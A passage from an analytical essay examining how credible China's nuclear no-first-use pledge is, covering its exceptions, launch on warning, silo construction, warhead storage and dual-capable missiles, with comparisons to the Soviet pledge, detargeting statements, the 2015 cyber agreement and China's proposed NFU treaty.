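According to Kristensen and colleagues, however, Chinese officials have said in private in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon also thinks China could consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command system, or did damage on the scale of a nuclear strike.

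Chinese experts disagree about what the policy should be. Cheng reports that some would allow first use after an attack that hits critical infrastructure or poses an "enormous threat". Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who directed a centre at China's Academy of Military Science, supports the pledge but explains that others do not because they fear conventional strikes would destroy many Chinese missiles and American defences would stop the rest.

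Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how large a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would have to be to prompt a nuclear response. A stray bomb on one launcher is very different from a campaign that destroys half the force. China benefits from this uncertainty because it can call its pledge unconditional and still discourage American commanders from bombing its missile bases. But a pledge with a private exception is less transparent than it appears.

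### Nuclear use on or around Taiwan

The pledge limits when China may use nuclear weapons and does not mention where. On a plain reading, a nuclear strike on Taiwan or on American ships near it would be first use unless an enemy had already used a nuclear weapon.

Taiwan cannot rely on China's separate promise to non-nuclear states, because Beijing regards the island as part of China and not as a state. The foreign ministry does not mention Taiwan in the paragraphs of the NPT report containing the two promises. Beijing could therefore argue that its promises to other countries do not restrict its actions on its own territory, though that argument would not cover a strike on American forces.

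Chinese writers have instead mostly discussed whether China would keep the pledge in a war over Taiwan. According to Cheng, some, including Xu Weidi, have firmly denied that China would abandon it. Pan Zhenqiang, another retired major general who supports NFU, reports that its Chinese opponents think it would "put China in a very passive position" in such a war. Their complaint makes sense only if they believe the pledge covers a war over Taiwan.

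The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military, which Kristensen and colleagues quote, predicted that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. Because the worry is that China might break its pledge rather than use an exception in its wording, China could not remove that worry by rewording the pledge.

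### An explosion meant as a warning

A government losing a war might explode a nuclear weapon over empty ocean to show that it was prepared to go further. In ordinary language, that counts as using the weapon. Paragraph 13 supports this reading of "use", because it describes a raised alert and then a counterstrike after an attack, with no warning shot in between.

A government that wanted to get around the pledge could say that it had attacked nobody and had only conducted a test. For China, that would break its moratorium on nuclear testing, which the foreign ministry says it has always observed. China has also signed the comprehensive test ban, though it has not ratified it.

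The Chinese debate Cheng describes is about strikes and threats, so it gives little guidance on demonstrations. Cheng thinks China might regard nuclear signalling as compatible with NFU as long as no first nuclear strike followed. A demonstration explosion over the sea falls between signalling and a strike on an enemy. The Chinese government could settle whether NFU forbids such an explosion with a one-sentence public statement.

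### Launching before the first warhead lands

Whether launch on warning is first use depends on whether an enemy "uses" a nuclear weapon when it launches the missile or when the warhead goes off.

Chinese authorities have given conflicting answers on whether launch on warning would violate the no-first-use pledge. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Academy of Military Science, says China could launch a rapid counterattack once it had confirmed that nuclear missiles were on their way, and that this would not conflict with the pledge. Engineers at the Rocket Force's university have also described such a launch as a response to an enemy's first strike. But Fu Cong, when he headed the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that launch on warning would violate the pledge and called on all nuclear powers to give up the practice.

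The foreign ministry's 2026 report does not resolve the contradiction. Its phrase "suffers a nuclear attack" most naturally means that the country has already been hit. But one paragraph earlier, the report lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving, and these would help China fire before being hit.

The 2020 edition of the textbook drops the passage on launching before impact but still calls for a relatively high state of alert. Cheng infers that China wants to be able to launch quickly without committing itself to launch before the enemy's warheads explode. That is plausible, although an editor could have removed the passage for other reasons.

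The definition would matter much less in a false alarm, because if China launched in response to missiles that did not exist, it would have used nuclear weapons first, whatever its leaders believed. Hans Kristensen, whom Cheng cites, expects a Chinese launch-on-warning system to leave only a couple of minutes to deliberate.

The United States reduces this danger by requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor, usually satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile. Suppose each kind wrongly reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, requiring both instead of relying on one would cut false alarms from about one every three years to about one every 2,700 years.

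This protection fails when the missiles are real but carry conventional warheads, because satellites and radars would both detect them correctly. Chinese leaders would then have minutes to decide whether they were seeing a nuclear attack.

### Nuclear threats in a losing war

China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but its promise not to threaten to use them covers only non-nuclear-weapon states and nuclear-weapon-free zones. The foreign ministry adds that China "has never resorted to nuclear weapons to threaten any country", but this describes only the past. A Chinese leader who was losing a conventional war to the United States could therefore threaten a nuclear strike without breaking the pledge as worded, though the threat would work only if Washington believed that China might break the pledge.

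*The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, the 2004 manual for China's missile force, recommends threats of this kind. It lists situations that could justify "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence". According to Cheng's summary, these include an invasion, a threat to the regime, and conventional attacks on nuclear or energy facilities, political and economic centres, or large cities. The manual also reaffirms NFU and instructs officers to follow the highest command.

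The threshold is the point at which China would begin to deter an enemy with nuclear threats. Lowering it does not by itself authorise a nuclear strike. Cheng concludes that the manual supports NFU but makes it more ambiguous so that China can send nuclear signals in a crisis.

Specialists disagree about how much weight the manual deserves. Gregory Kulacki warns that Chinese military texts neither dictate nor directly reflect the views of the country's leaders. Cheng also credits Kulacki with the argument that the text may be a bluff to deter conventional attacks. But the manual was confidential, and a bluff has to reach the adversary, so the argument works better for the threats the manual recommends than for the manual itself. The manual's age is another reason for caution, since its writers were planning for a small force in a branch that Xi Jinping replaced with the Rocket Force in 2016.

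Some Chinese analysts doubt that nuclear threats or first strikes would help China. In 2022 Song Minghang, then a master's candidate at East China Normal University, analysed a hypothetical Chinese first strike on the United States and concluded that American defences would stop all but a few missiles. Song therefore recommended keeping NFU on practical grounds. Song probably overrates the defences, which Kristensen and colleagues say are not intended to stop Chinese missiles. But China would gain little even if most of its missiles got through, because the United States could still retaliate.

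Chinese researchers have also studied Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. Chen Jianmin of the Academy of Military Science argued that these lacked credibility because Russia itself faced no serious threat. Cheng thinks this might make China more cautious about nuclear signalling. It could also make China less cautious, since a Chinese leadership that feared for its survival might expect Washington to take its threats seriously. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, warns that battlefield defeats could make Chinese leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons, even if they had not intended to before the war.

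### The white paper that left out the pledge

In April 2013 the Chinese government published a defence white paper, *The Diversified Employment of China's Armed Forces*, that did not mention NFU. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment took the omission as one of several signs that the policy might be changing. According to Cheng, Acton also noted that China's wording had changed from "is adhering" to "has adhered", and that Xi had not mentioned the pledge in a speech to the missile force in December 2012.

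Yao replied within days, arguing that the white paper had a new format and that restating the whole nuclear policy was outside its scope. The paper also described the missile force's nuclear role as deterring nuclear attack and "carrying out nuclear counterattacks", as NFU would require.

Yao turned out to be right about the policy, since the 2019 and 2025 white papers both contain the pledge. Acton's inference was still reasonable when he made it, because if China wants repeating the pledge to reassure other countries, it has to expect them to worry when it leaves the pledge out.

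Cheng thinks that Beijing now knows how closely foreigners read these documents, so any future omission would probably be deliberate. Acton and Yao, both well-informed specialists, were arguing over a verb and a missing sentence because China had published almost nothing about the forces themselves.

### New silos in the desert

Forces can be hard to interpret too, because any missile that can be used to retaliate can also be used first. In 2021 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, said that China's growing force of intercontinental missiles gave it a "de facto first-strike capability". Kristensen replied that one could say the same of any nuclear-armed state. A more useful test is whether a country that planned only to retaliate would want a particular weapon or practice, and whether one that planned to strike first would want it more.

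Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles in its northern deserts, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The Pentagon estimates in its 2025 report that more than 100 of them contain missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though crews could have loaded missiles when no satellite was overhead.

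The silos are consistent with both retaliation and first use, but retaliation explains their number better. They are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would have to aim at each one separately. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each silo to allow for failures would need 640, more than a third of deployed US warheads. The fields are also too deep inside China for American conventional cruise missiles to reach, which removes some of the pressure on China to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack.

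A limited first strike, for example against one American base, would need only a few missiles. Disarming the United States would require finding American submarines at sea, and 320 more silos would not help with that. The silos would look more threatening if each missile carried several warheads, because it could then attack several targets. Kristensen and colleagues assume that the type of missile the Pentagon thinks is in the silos carries one warhead.

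However, because silos cannot move, their owner has a reason to fire before they are hit. Kristensen and colleagues point out that for decades China planned to arm its older, silo-based DF-5 missiles in a crisis and launch them before an enemy could destroy them. China is now increasing the number of DF-5 silos from 18 to 48.

Outsiders can also be wrong about whether a visible weapon works. American intelligence reports in early 2024 described corruption in the missile force and silo lids that would not open properly. That spring, camouflage structures appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, and Kristensen and colleagues think crews were repairing the lids. Until then, part of the new force that looked formidable in satellite images may have been unable to fire.

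### Where the warheads are and how ready the missiles are

China's practice of storing warheads separately from missiles is the best physical evidence for its no-first-use pledge. Kristensen and colleagues believe that nearly all Chinese warheads are in storage, at regional sites or a central underground site in the Qinling mountains.

This fits a policy of retaliation much better than a plan for a surprise attack, but it does not prevent first use later in a crisis. A country planning to strike first can attach its warheads beforehand, and one expecting an attack would do the same, so foreign intelligence agencies that saw warheads leaving storage could not be sure what China intended.

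The practice of storing warheads apart from missiles is also weakening. SIPRI estimated in 2024 that China had mounted about 24 warheads on missiles, and the FAS estimate for 2026 lists 34 as deployed. Choi (2026) reports in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* that SIPRI thinks China may be deploying more. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it. Armed patrols would suit a policy of retaliation, since submarines are hard to find and cannot collect warheads from mountain storage during a war.

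China may also be moving warheads closer to the silos. It has built underground facilities at Hami and has been tunnelling at Yumen since early 2025, and either site could store warheads. Brigade crews would probably attach the warheads at the silos. This would shorten the time between an order and a launch and leave less for foreign satellites to detect.

Politics as well as NFU may help explain separate storage. Xi has purged many senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, and Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him unlikely to hand them warheads in normal times. If distrust is the reason, Xi could hand over the warheads once he had commanders he trusted, without any change in nuclear policy.

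The "moderate level of alert" in paragraph 13 covers both the units that the Pentagon believes are at higher readiness and those that keep their warheads separate from their missiles. Rocket Force brigades also hold "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty" drills, in which one battalion prepares to launch rapidly. Brigades can run these drills without nuclear warheads.

Analysts have reconstructed six steps leading to a launch. Day-to-day readiness comes first, followed by three rising levels of alert. At the highest level, designated base commanders may launch once they receive a formal order from the Central Military Commission. A preparatory order first sets the timing and sends mobile launchers to their firing sites, and the formal order then starts the launch. These steps would look much the same before a first strike as before a retaliatory one.

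The Rocket Force's launch exercises are more revealing. In an earlier study that Cheng cites, Zhao found that the exercises assume an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, and that crews practise in conditions of radioactive contamination. A force that planned only to strike first would have little reason to rehearse this. The exercises do not rule out first use, because crews trained this way could also launch before an attack, but they are what one would expect if officers took the pledge seriously.

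### Satellites and radars

China long maintained that it did not need early warning because enough of its weapons would survive an attack, but it has since changed its approach. The Pentagon counted five probable early-warning satellites in early 2025, while Cheng lists three, which China describes as communications satellites. Cheng also names five places with large warning radars, from Xinjiang in the far west to Shandong on the east coast. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2024 that China was connecting its newer silos to a launch-on-warning system.

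Chinese crews seem to be practising launch on warning. In a November 2021 exercise, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the crews to launch from where they stood. Reports of the exercise did not say whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles. Decker Eveleth, an American analyst, has suggested that China's test launch into the Pacific in September 2024 may also have simulated a launch on warning.

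Early warning fits retaliation better than first use, since a country that strikes first knows when the war will start. It could help a first striker by guiding missile defences against the enemy's remaining missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues think China may want it partly for missile defence.

Early warning is awkward for China under Fu's definition of NFU. It suits a purely retaliatory force, but its most obvious use is to launch on warning, which Fu said would violate the pledge. Kristensen and colleagues note that China could also use the warning to disperse its launchers and then wait. The United States and Russia both keep silo-based missiles ready to launch on warning and insist that this is stabilising, so neither is well placed to treat the same preparations by China as proof of aggression.

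### Missiles that carry either kind of warhead

The DF-26 is a mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach the American bases on Guam. It can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. According to Pentagon figures that Kristensen and colleagues cite, China had 18 launchers in 2018 and 300 by 2025, with 550 missiles. Most of these probably have conventional missions, and Kristensen and colleagues assign about 100 nuclear warheads to the force. At least one brigade, at Korla in Xinjiang, reportedly trains for both nuclear and conventional missions.

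The DF-26 missile is the part of China's nuclear forces that is hardest to reconcile with a policy of retaliation alone, although it does not contradict one. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and considers the DF-26 well suited to carry them. A country losing a war at sea might be tempted to use a small, accurate nuclear weapon first, against a military base. But a country that planned only to retaliate might also want such a weapon. If the United States used one small nuclear weapon near Taiwan, China could respond in kind instead of having to choose between doing nothing and destroying an American city.

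In 2018, Chinese writers began warning that the United States might use tactical nuclear weapons in a Taiwan war and called for China to be able to respond in proportion. Cheng finds that this fear probably drives Chinese interest in such weapons, but adds that China could later use them for limited threats or strikes, whatever its original reason for building them.

Mixing conventional and nuclear warheads is dangerous whatever either side intends. Some sources say crews can swap a DF-26's warhead in the field, even when the missile is on its launcher. American forces trying to stop conventional attacks on Guam would hunt for DF-26 launchers and might destroy nuclear-armed ones by accident. China would then have suffered a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, and its officials' private statements about that case differ from the public pledge. American officers who detected a DF-26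 launch might also mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one.

American analysts tend to assume that China mixes its nuclear and conventional forces on purpose, to make an enemy hesitate. David Logan, whom Cheng cites, finds that Chinese analysts often do not see the mixing as intentional. China could reduce the confusion by saying which brigades have nuclear missions, but that would disclose capabilities, and China ranks transparency of capabilities below transparency of intentions.

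### Rival readings of the build-up

American officials have drawn the most alarming conclusions from these forces. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, called the build-up a "strategic breakout" and said he could drive a truck through China's NFU policy. The latest Pentagon report is calmer in tone. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), it emphasised President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations but still described a "massive nuclear expansion" and "no appetite" in China for arms control talks.

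The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) also describes the nuclear force as part of a wider military plan, under which the Chinese armed forces must be able by 2027 to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan and achieve "strategic counterbalance" against the United States in nuclear and other strategic fields. On this reading, nuclear weapons would help China win a conventional war by discouraging American intervention. China could gain that benefit without using them first, as long as Washington worried that intervening could lead to a nuclear exchange.

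Cheng tests the narrower claim that China is moving away from NFU, using five possible signs. Two are present: more warheads on missiles and higher alert. Three are absent: exercises that rehearse first use, official silence about the pledge, and more Chinese writing in favour of dropping it. Cheng concludes that a wish for faster retaliation can explain the changes in the forces. This reading is fair, but two of the three absent signs concern public statements, and Beijing restricts public discussion of nuclear policy.

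Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, attributes the same forces to a change of adversary. After border clashes in 1969, China built its nuclear force mainly against the Soviet Union. Once it could strike back at Soviet cities, its leaders judged the force sufficient and stopped expanding it. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. By then the United States had missile defences and accurate weapons for destroying missiles on the ground.

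Zhang's account is more specific than the official claim that China keeps its forces at a minimum, because it identifies a time when China had enough weapons and stopped building more. It also implies a test. If the size of the arsenal depends on American defences and strike weapons, as Zhang argues, Chinese construction should slow when the United States limits them, which it shows no sign of doing.

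Zhao is more doubtful that China's aims have stayed the same. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), he asked whether China still wanted only nuclear stability with the United States, given its nuclear expansion, its interest in launching under attack and its stated ambition to build a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". The subtitle of his essay in *The Bomb is Back* (2026) refers to a "myth of China's nuclear restraint". According to Semafor's summary, Zhao thinks Chinese leaders believed that looking weak was inviting American assertiveness, and wanted to undermine US confidence in its own dominance.

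If Zhang is right, China can stop expanding its arsenal once it is sure it can retaliate, whereas Zhao's explanation implies no obvious stopping point, because the goal is to change American behaviour. But Zhao's explanation is also compatible with NFU, since a government can want a large arsenal for its political effect without ever intending to use it first.

Chinese officials deny that anything basic has changed. In its NPT report, the foreign ministry says that using nuclear weapons as instruments of war is "unrealistic and extremely dangerous", and that China has kept its pledge through Cold War threats and the present tensions. China has never used a nuclear weapon, but no other country has used one since 1945 either, including those that keep the option of striking first, so China's record provides little evidence about the pledge's effect.

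In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao explains why each side finds the other's reading implausible. Chinese analysts judge a nuclear strategy by whether a country would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war. They see China's declared policy as passing both tests, and American policy, which keeps the option of first use and tries to limit damage from retaliation, as aggressive. American strategists tend to assume that any nuclear power will use its weapons for coercion when it can, so they expect China to threaten escalation if it is losing a conventional war, regardless of its declared policy.

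According to Semafor, Zhao also found that many senior Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy. If so, the assurances of Yao, Pan and Fu are good evidence of how Chinese specialists have understood the pledge but much weaker evidence of what Xi would order in a war.

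## How other pledges fared and what would make one checkable

The closest precedent for China's no-first-use (NFU) pledge is the Soviet Union's, made in 1982. Researchers later read secret planning documents from a Soviet ally, so they can compare the pledge with what officers were preparing to do. China has also promised not to aim its missiles at other nuclear powers and not to steal foreign companies' secrets. These two promises differed greatly in how they could be checked.

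### The Soviet pledge of 1982

In June 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced in a message to the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The pledge took effect immediately and had no exceptions, but Brezhnev added that Soviet policy would take account of whether other nuclear powers followed his example. In *A Net Assessment of “No First Use” and “Sole Purpose” Nuclear Policies*, Costlow (2021) interprets this as a near-explicit threat to withdraw the pledge. Costlow opposes an American no-first-use policy and presents the Soviet case as a warning.

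In 1983, foreigners could see Soviet missiles but not Soviet war plans. That year, the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, compared two Soviet promises in testimony to Congress. He could report that Moscow had deployed 50 more SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each, since saying it would freeze their deployment. He had no similar way to check a general promise about first use, so he judged it by the Soviet record on other promises.

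In a 1985 paper for the CIA, Fritz Ermarth, the senior US intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, wrote that Soviet commanders still believed in striking first if a nuclear exchange looked imminent. But he thought the pledge indicated that they wanted any war to be conventional. The Soviet Union and its allies had stronger conventional forces in Europe than NATO did, so they stood to gain if neither side used nuclear weapons.

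Better evidence became available after German reunification in October 1990, when the Federal Republic took over the East German army's records. About 25,000 documents on war planning by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had escaped destruction. The German Defence Ministry published a study of them in 1992, which Mark Kramer translated for the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (Békés and Kramer, 1992).

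Researchers who used these archives agree that the Pact planned to use nuclear weapons first, but they disagree about when. Lothar Rühl concluded that the Pact would have used them in an assault on West Germany even if NATO fought only with conventional weapons. Heuser (1993), in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, found that Pact forces in exercises aimed to reach the English Channel within days. According to Costlow's summary of her article, most exercises began with a NATO attack that went badly. In these scenarios, NATO commanders then asked permission to use nuclear weapons, and the Pact detected their preparations and struck before they could. The National Security Archive (2005), a research group that publishes declassified documents, also describes a plan to use nuclear weapons first, apparently to pre-empt NATO.

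If Rühl is right, the pledge was false. In Heuser's scenario, Pact officers could tell themselves that NATO had started the nuclear war by preparing for it. Pact doctrine also included a "meeting strike", in which both sides would fire at nearly the same moment. The historian R. Craig Nation thinks planners invented this concept to hide the contradiction between the pledge and their real plans. A country that fires at weapons still being readied has used nuclear weapons first. This goes further than launch on warning, because the enemy has not fired and might never do so.

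Other evidence, most of it from Soviet officials, suggests that the Soviet Union took its no-first-use pledge seriously. Andrei Kokoshin, then at a Moscow research institute, said in 1987 that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had defended the pledge in print because officers were criticising it in private. Officers would have had less reason to object if they had expected to ignore it. General Nikolai Chervov said that year that the army had removed every mention of a first nuclear strike from its manuals and now trained its troops accordingly. According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government records, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the general staff, told American interviewers that the Soviet Union had never intended to use nuclear weapons first.

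Costlow thinks Chervov was badly misinformed or, more likely, spreading propaganda. That is a reasonable guess, but the East German files mainly record the alliance's plans and exercises, so they cast doubt on Chervov's claim about Soviet manuals without disproving it. Akhromeev had an obvious interest in defending the state he had served. Nation looked for an effect on Soviet planning for war in Europe and found none.

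A war plan also does not show whether the leader would have given the order. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) reports a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev trembled when officers asked him to press a button, and checked with his defence minister that this was definitely an exercise. The archives therefore prove that the Soviet military and its allies prepared for first use and that the 1982 pledge did little or nothing to stop them, but they cannot prove that Brezhnev was lying about what he himself would do.

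Russia dropped the pledge in November 1993, which required only a new doctrine. By then it had lost its allies and much of its conventional strength, so a promise to fight without nuclear weapons was no longer in its interest. The Clinton administration responded that the United States and its allies had never taken the pledge as a serious guide to Soviet behaviour in a war.

American nuclear strategists often cite the history of the Soviet no-first-use (NFU) pledge as a reason to doubt China's. It does show that a government can repeat such a pledge for years while its officers rehearse something else. The American physicist Richard Garwin, who took part in talks with Soviet weapons specialists from 1981, said he disbelieved the Soviet pledge because the Soviet Union never adopted a posture consistent with it. That reason applies less well to China, whose separate warhead storage and retaliation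 drills fit its pledge fairly well. Russia also found the pledge unattractive once its conventional forces had weakened, whereas China's have so far grown much stronger since 1964, though a defeat over Taiwan could quickly change that.

### Missiles aimed at nobody

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic missiles would "not be targeted". They said that for the first time in nearly half a century, the two countries would stop running their nuclear forces day to day as though they were adversaries (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994).

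China then made similar promises, listed in a *Fact Sheet* (2004) from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China and Russia agreed in September 1994 not to target each other, and China and the United States did the same in June 1998. In the spring of 2000, all five NPT nuclear-weapon states declared that their weapons were not aimed at any country. Their leaders repeated the declaration in January 2022.

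The wording is clear enough, but outsiders cannot observe whether anyone has complied. A missile's target is a set of coordinates in a computer, so satellites cannot photograph it, and none of the statements provided for inspections. Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that commanders could reload the coordinates within seconds. A government that removed its targets in 1994 would have looked the same from abroad as one that never did or one that put them back the next morning.

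No later evidence has settled which governments complied, so the statements are almost no evidence of anyone's intentions. They may have had a small safety benefit, since a missile fired by accident would do less harm if it were aimed at open ocean. Every government wants to limit that harm, and none would gain much by lying about where its missiles are aimed.

In China's case, the physical state of the missiles was more reassuring than the statement. The long-range missiles could take hours to fuel, so loading target coordinates would have been the quickest part of preparing an attack.

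### The promise to stop commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover hacking for ordinary espionage. That year, American officials blamed Chinese hackers for stealing background-check records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, a theft the pledge would not have forbidden.

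The promise was therefore precise about the purpose of a theft, which is hard to prove. A Chinese agency that stole an aircraft engine design could say the air force needed it. The thefts themselves were easier to detect. Companies and their security firms find many break-ins and can often trace them, with some uncertainty, to groups they have seen before.

The security firm FireEye published the best-known measurement in *Red Line Drawn* (2016). It counted successful break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests, and found that the number had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. Even so, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Another firm, CrowdStrike, reported catching hackers linked to China trying to enter an American company's network the day after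 the announcement.

FireEye did not attribute most of the decline to the agreement, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents reached the agreement. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to steal secrets on the side for private buyers. In the summer of 2015 American officials told reporters that they were preparing sanctions. Some of the apparent decline may also have been better concealment, as work moved from conspicuous military units to more careful hackers under the Ministry of State Security.

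By 2018 American officials thought the restraint was over. In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies in at least a dozen American states in association with China's Ministry of State Security. It said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation. Prosecutors dated part of that campaign to 2014, so some of the hacking may never have stopped.

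The threat of sanctions probably explains part of the fall, though nobody can say how much. It would also help explain the relapse, because by 2018 Washington was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods anyway and Beijing had less to lose. American officials could at least argue from a record of hundreds of break-ins. Such a record builds up when a promise covers something that happens every week, and foreigners can adjust their trust as it changes. A no-first-use pledge has no comparable record, since a government can break it only by starting a nuclear war.

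### China's proposed treaty

China has tried since the 1990s to turn its NFU pledge into a shared commitment. In January 1994, two months after Russia dropped the Soviet pledge, China sent the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft "Treaty on Mutual No-First-Use of Nuclear Weapons" and proposed early consultations. The four did not take up the draft as a group.

Russia did agree to a bilateral version on 3 September 1994, when the Chinese and Russian presidents signed a joint statement promising not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. They reaffirmed the promise in an April 1996 declaration circulated by the United Nations, and Costlow notes that the two countries' 2001 friendship treaty also contains it. He found almost no public information about whether either government believes the other would keep it.

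The fullest recent version of China's proposal is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), a working paper of two pages that China submitted in July 2024 to a meeting preparing for the 2026 NPT conference. It invites the five to conclude a treaty or issue a political statement. The suggested treaty would bind them as follows:

- Each party would promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons against another party, "at any time and under any circumstances".
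- Each would support the early conclusion of a separate treaty protecting non-nuclear states and nuclear-weapon-free zones.
- A party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.
- The treaty would have no time limit, and no party could attach reservations to it.

The treaty would be narrower than China's own pledge, which covers every country, because it would cover only its five parties. The United States could still use nuclear weapons first against North Korea, and China could do so against India, without violating it. A Chinese nuclear strike on American ships near Taiwan would be a violation, but one on Taiwan alone might not be, because Taiwan would not be a party. Japan and South Korea would have to rely on China's separate promise to non-nuclear states. Mount points out that China has never said publicly whether that promise extends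 to countries under American nuclear protection.

The suggested treaty's other weakness is its withdrawal clause, which China's own pledge does not have. The clause does not mention a notice period, whereas a state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the UN Security Council. A government that was losing a war could announce that its supreme interests were in danger and withdraw the same day. Negotiators could easily add a notice period, since the working paper is only a list of elements.

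China's no-first-use (NFU) proposal contains no provision for checking compliance. It does not define "use" or "first", and it does not ask for declarations, inspections, limits on alert levels or consultations about suspicious activity. Although inspectors cannot check a future decision to use nuclear weapons first, they could check for preparations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is more demanding about other states' warheads. In April 2026 it called on the largest nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding manner", while still offering a political statement as an alternative to an NFU treaty.

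Diplomats briefly had a draft that tied the NFU pledge to force posture. Do Hung Viet, president of the NPT conference, circulated it on 6 May 2026 as the first draft of the conference's final document. According to *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026), published by the British disarmament group Salisbury CND, it included a request for nuclear-weapon states to declare NFU "and to undertake doctrinal and force posture measures to this effect". China and the Non-Aligned Movement, which has 117 members in the treaty, had campaigned for NFU language. Salisbury CND explains the posture clause as an answer to complaints that China's pledge is not credible.

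The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists no first use (NFU) among the points that negotiators had removed or weakened by the time the conference failed on 22 May. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft. They do not say who objected to NFU. The United States, Britain and France had an obvious reason to object, since they reject NFU, and China might have welcomed the declaration but disliked the measures to match it.

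### Alberque's objections

William Alberque, a former director of NATO's arms control centre, makes the most direct case against the Chinese proposal in *China and No First Use*. He thinks China uses the proposal to distract attention from its build-up, deny that it needs to be transparent, and delay a response from other countries.

He cites the timing of China's proposals. By his account, China announced NFU in 1964 to soften criticism of its decision to build nuclear weapons. It circulated the draft treaty in 1994 while refusing to join the other nuclear powers' testing moratorium, and carried out two tests that disrupted arms control talks. It revived the proposal in 2024 in the middle of its largest nuclear expansion.

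These dates are suggestive, but China has advocated NFU for so long that critics could match the campaign to almost any embarrassing event. China also kept the pledge through long periods when its arsenal hardly grew and it had little to distract anyone from. In a conference paper posted by Pugwash (2018), a disarmament organisation of scientists and scholars, the retired general Pan Zhenqiang describes NFU as China's fundamental doctrine as well as its declared policy. Even if Alberque is right about why China proposed a treaty in 2024, the treaty could still be worth having. His charge of delay is harder to answer, because five days after the date on the working paper, China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

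Alberque also objects that the treaty would leave out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. This is a real gap, though few arms control agreements have included every nuclear-armed state, and New START had only two parties. He adds that giving up first use would make Pakistan less able to deter India's stronger conventional forces. That is an argument against extending the treaty to Pakistan, which China has not proposed.

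Alberque's strongest objection is that an attacker can start a conventional war with less fear of the consequences if it knows its victim will not use nuclear weapons first. He thinks an American pledge could embolden China over Taiwan, Russia against NATO and North Korea against South Korea. The Soviet case supports him, since Moscow offered no first use when it had the stronger army and withdrew the offer when it did not. China's proposal would likewise suit Beijing better as the conventional balance around Taiwan moves in its favour.

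How much the United States would give up by signing a no-first-use (NFU) treaty depends on how much its threat of first use deters now. Mount reports that most American defence officials regard first use as virtually unthinkable, and that many doubt it could save the United States from losing a conventional war. If Chinese leaders agree, Washington would give up little by renouncing it. But an adversary that sees even a small chance of nuclear use may be more cautious than one that sees none. Allied governments in Asia have told Washington that they value that caution, and an NFU treaty would reduce it whether or not China was sincere.

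Alberque wants other states to insist that China threaten its neighbours less, disclose more about its arsenal and take part seriously in arms control. Washington could demand some of these changes in return for a no-first-use agreement. Tong Zhao argues in *It's Time to Talk About No First Use* that an open-ended discussion would let the United States find out whether China is sincere in presenting no first use as the way into serious nuclear talks. If China refused to discuss how its forces fit the pledge, the refusal would be better evidence for Alberque's case than the dates of China's proposals.

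### Two ways to tie the pledge to posture

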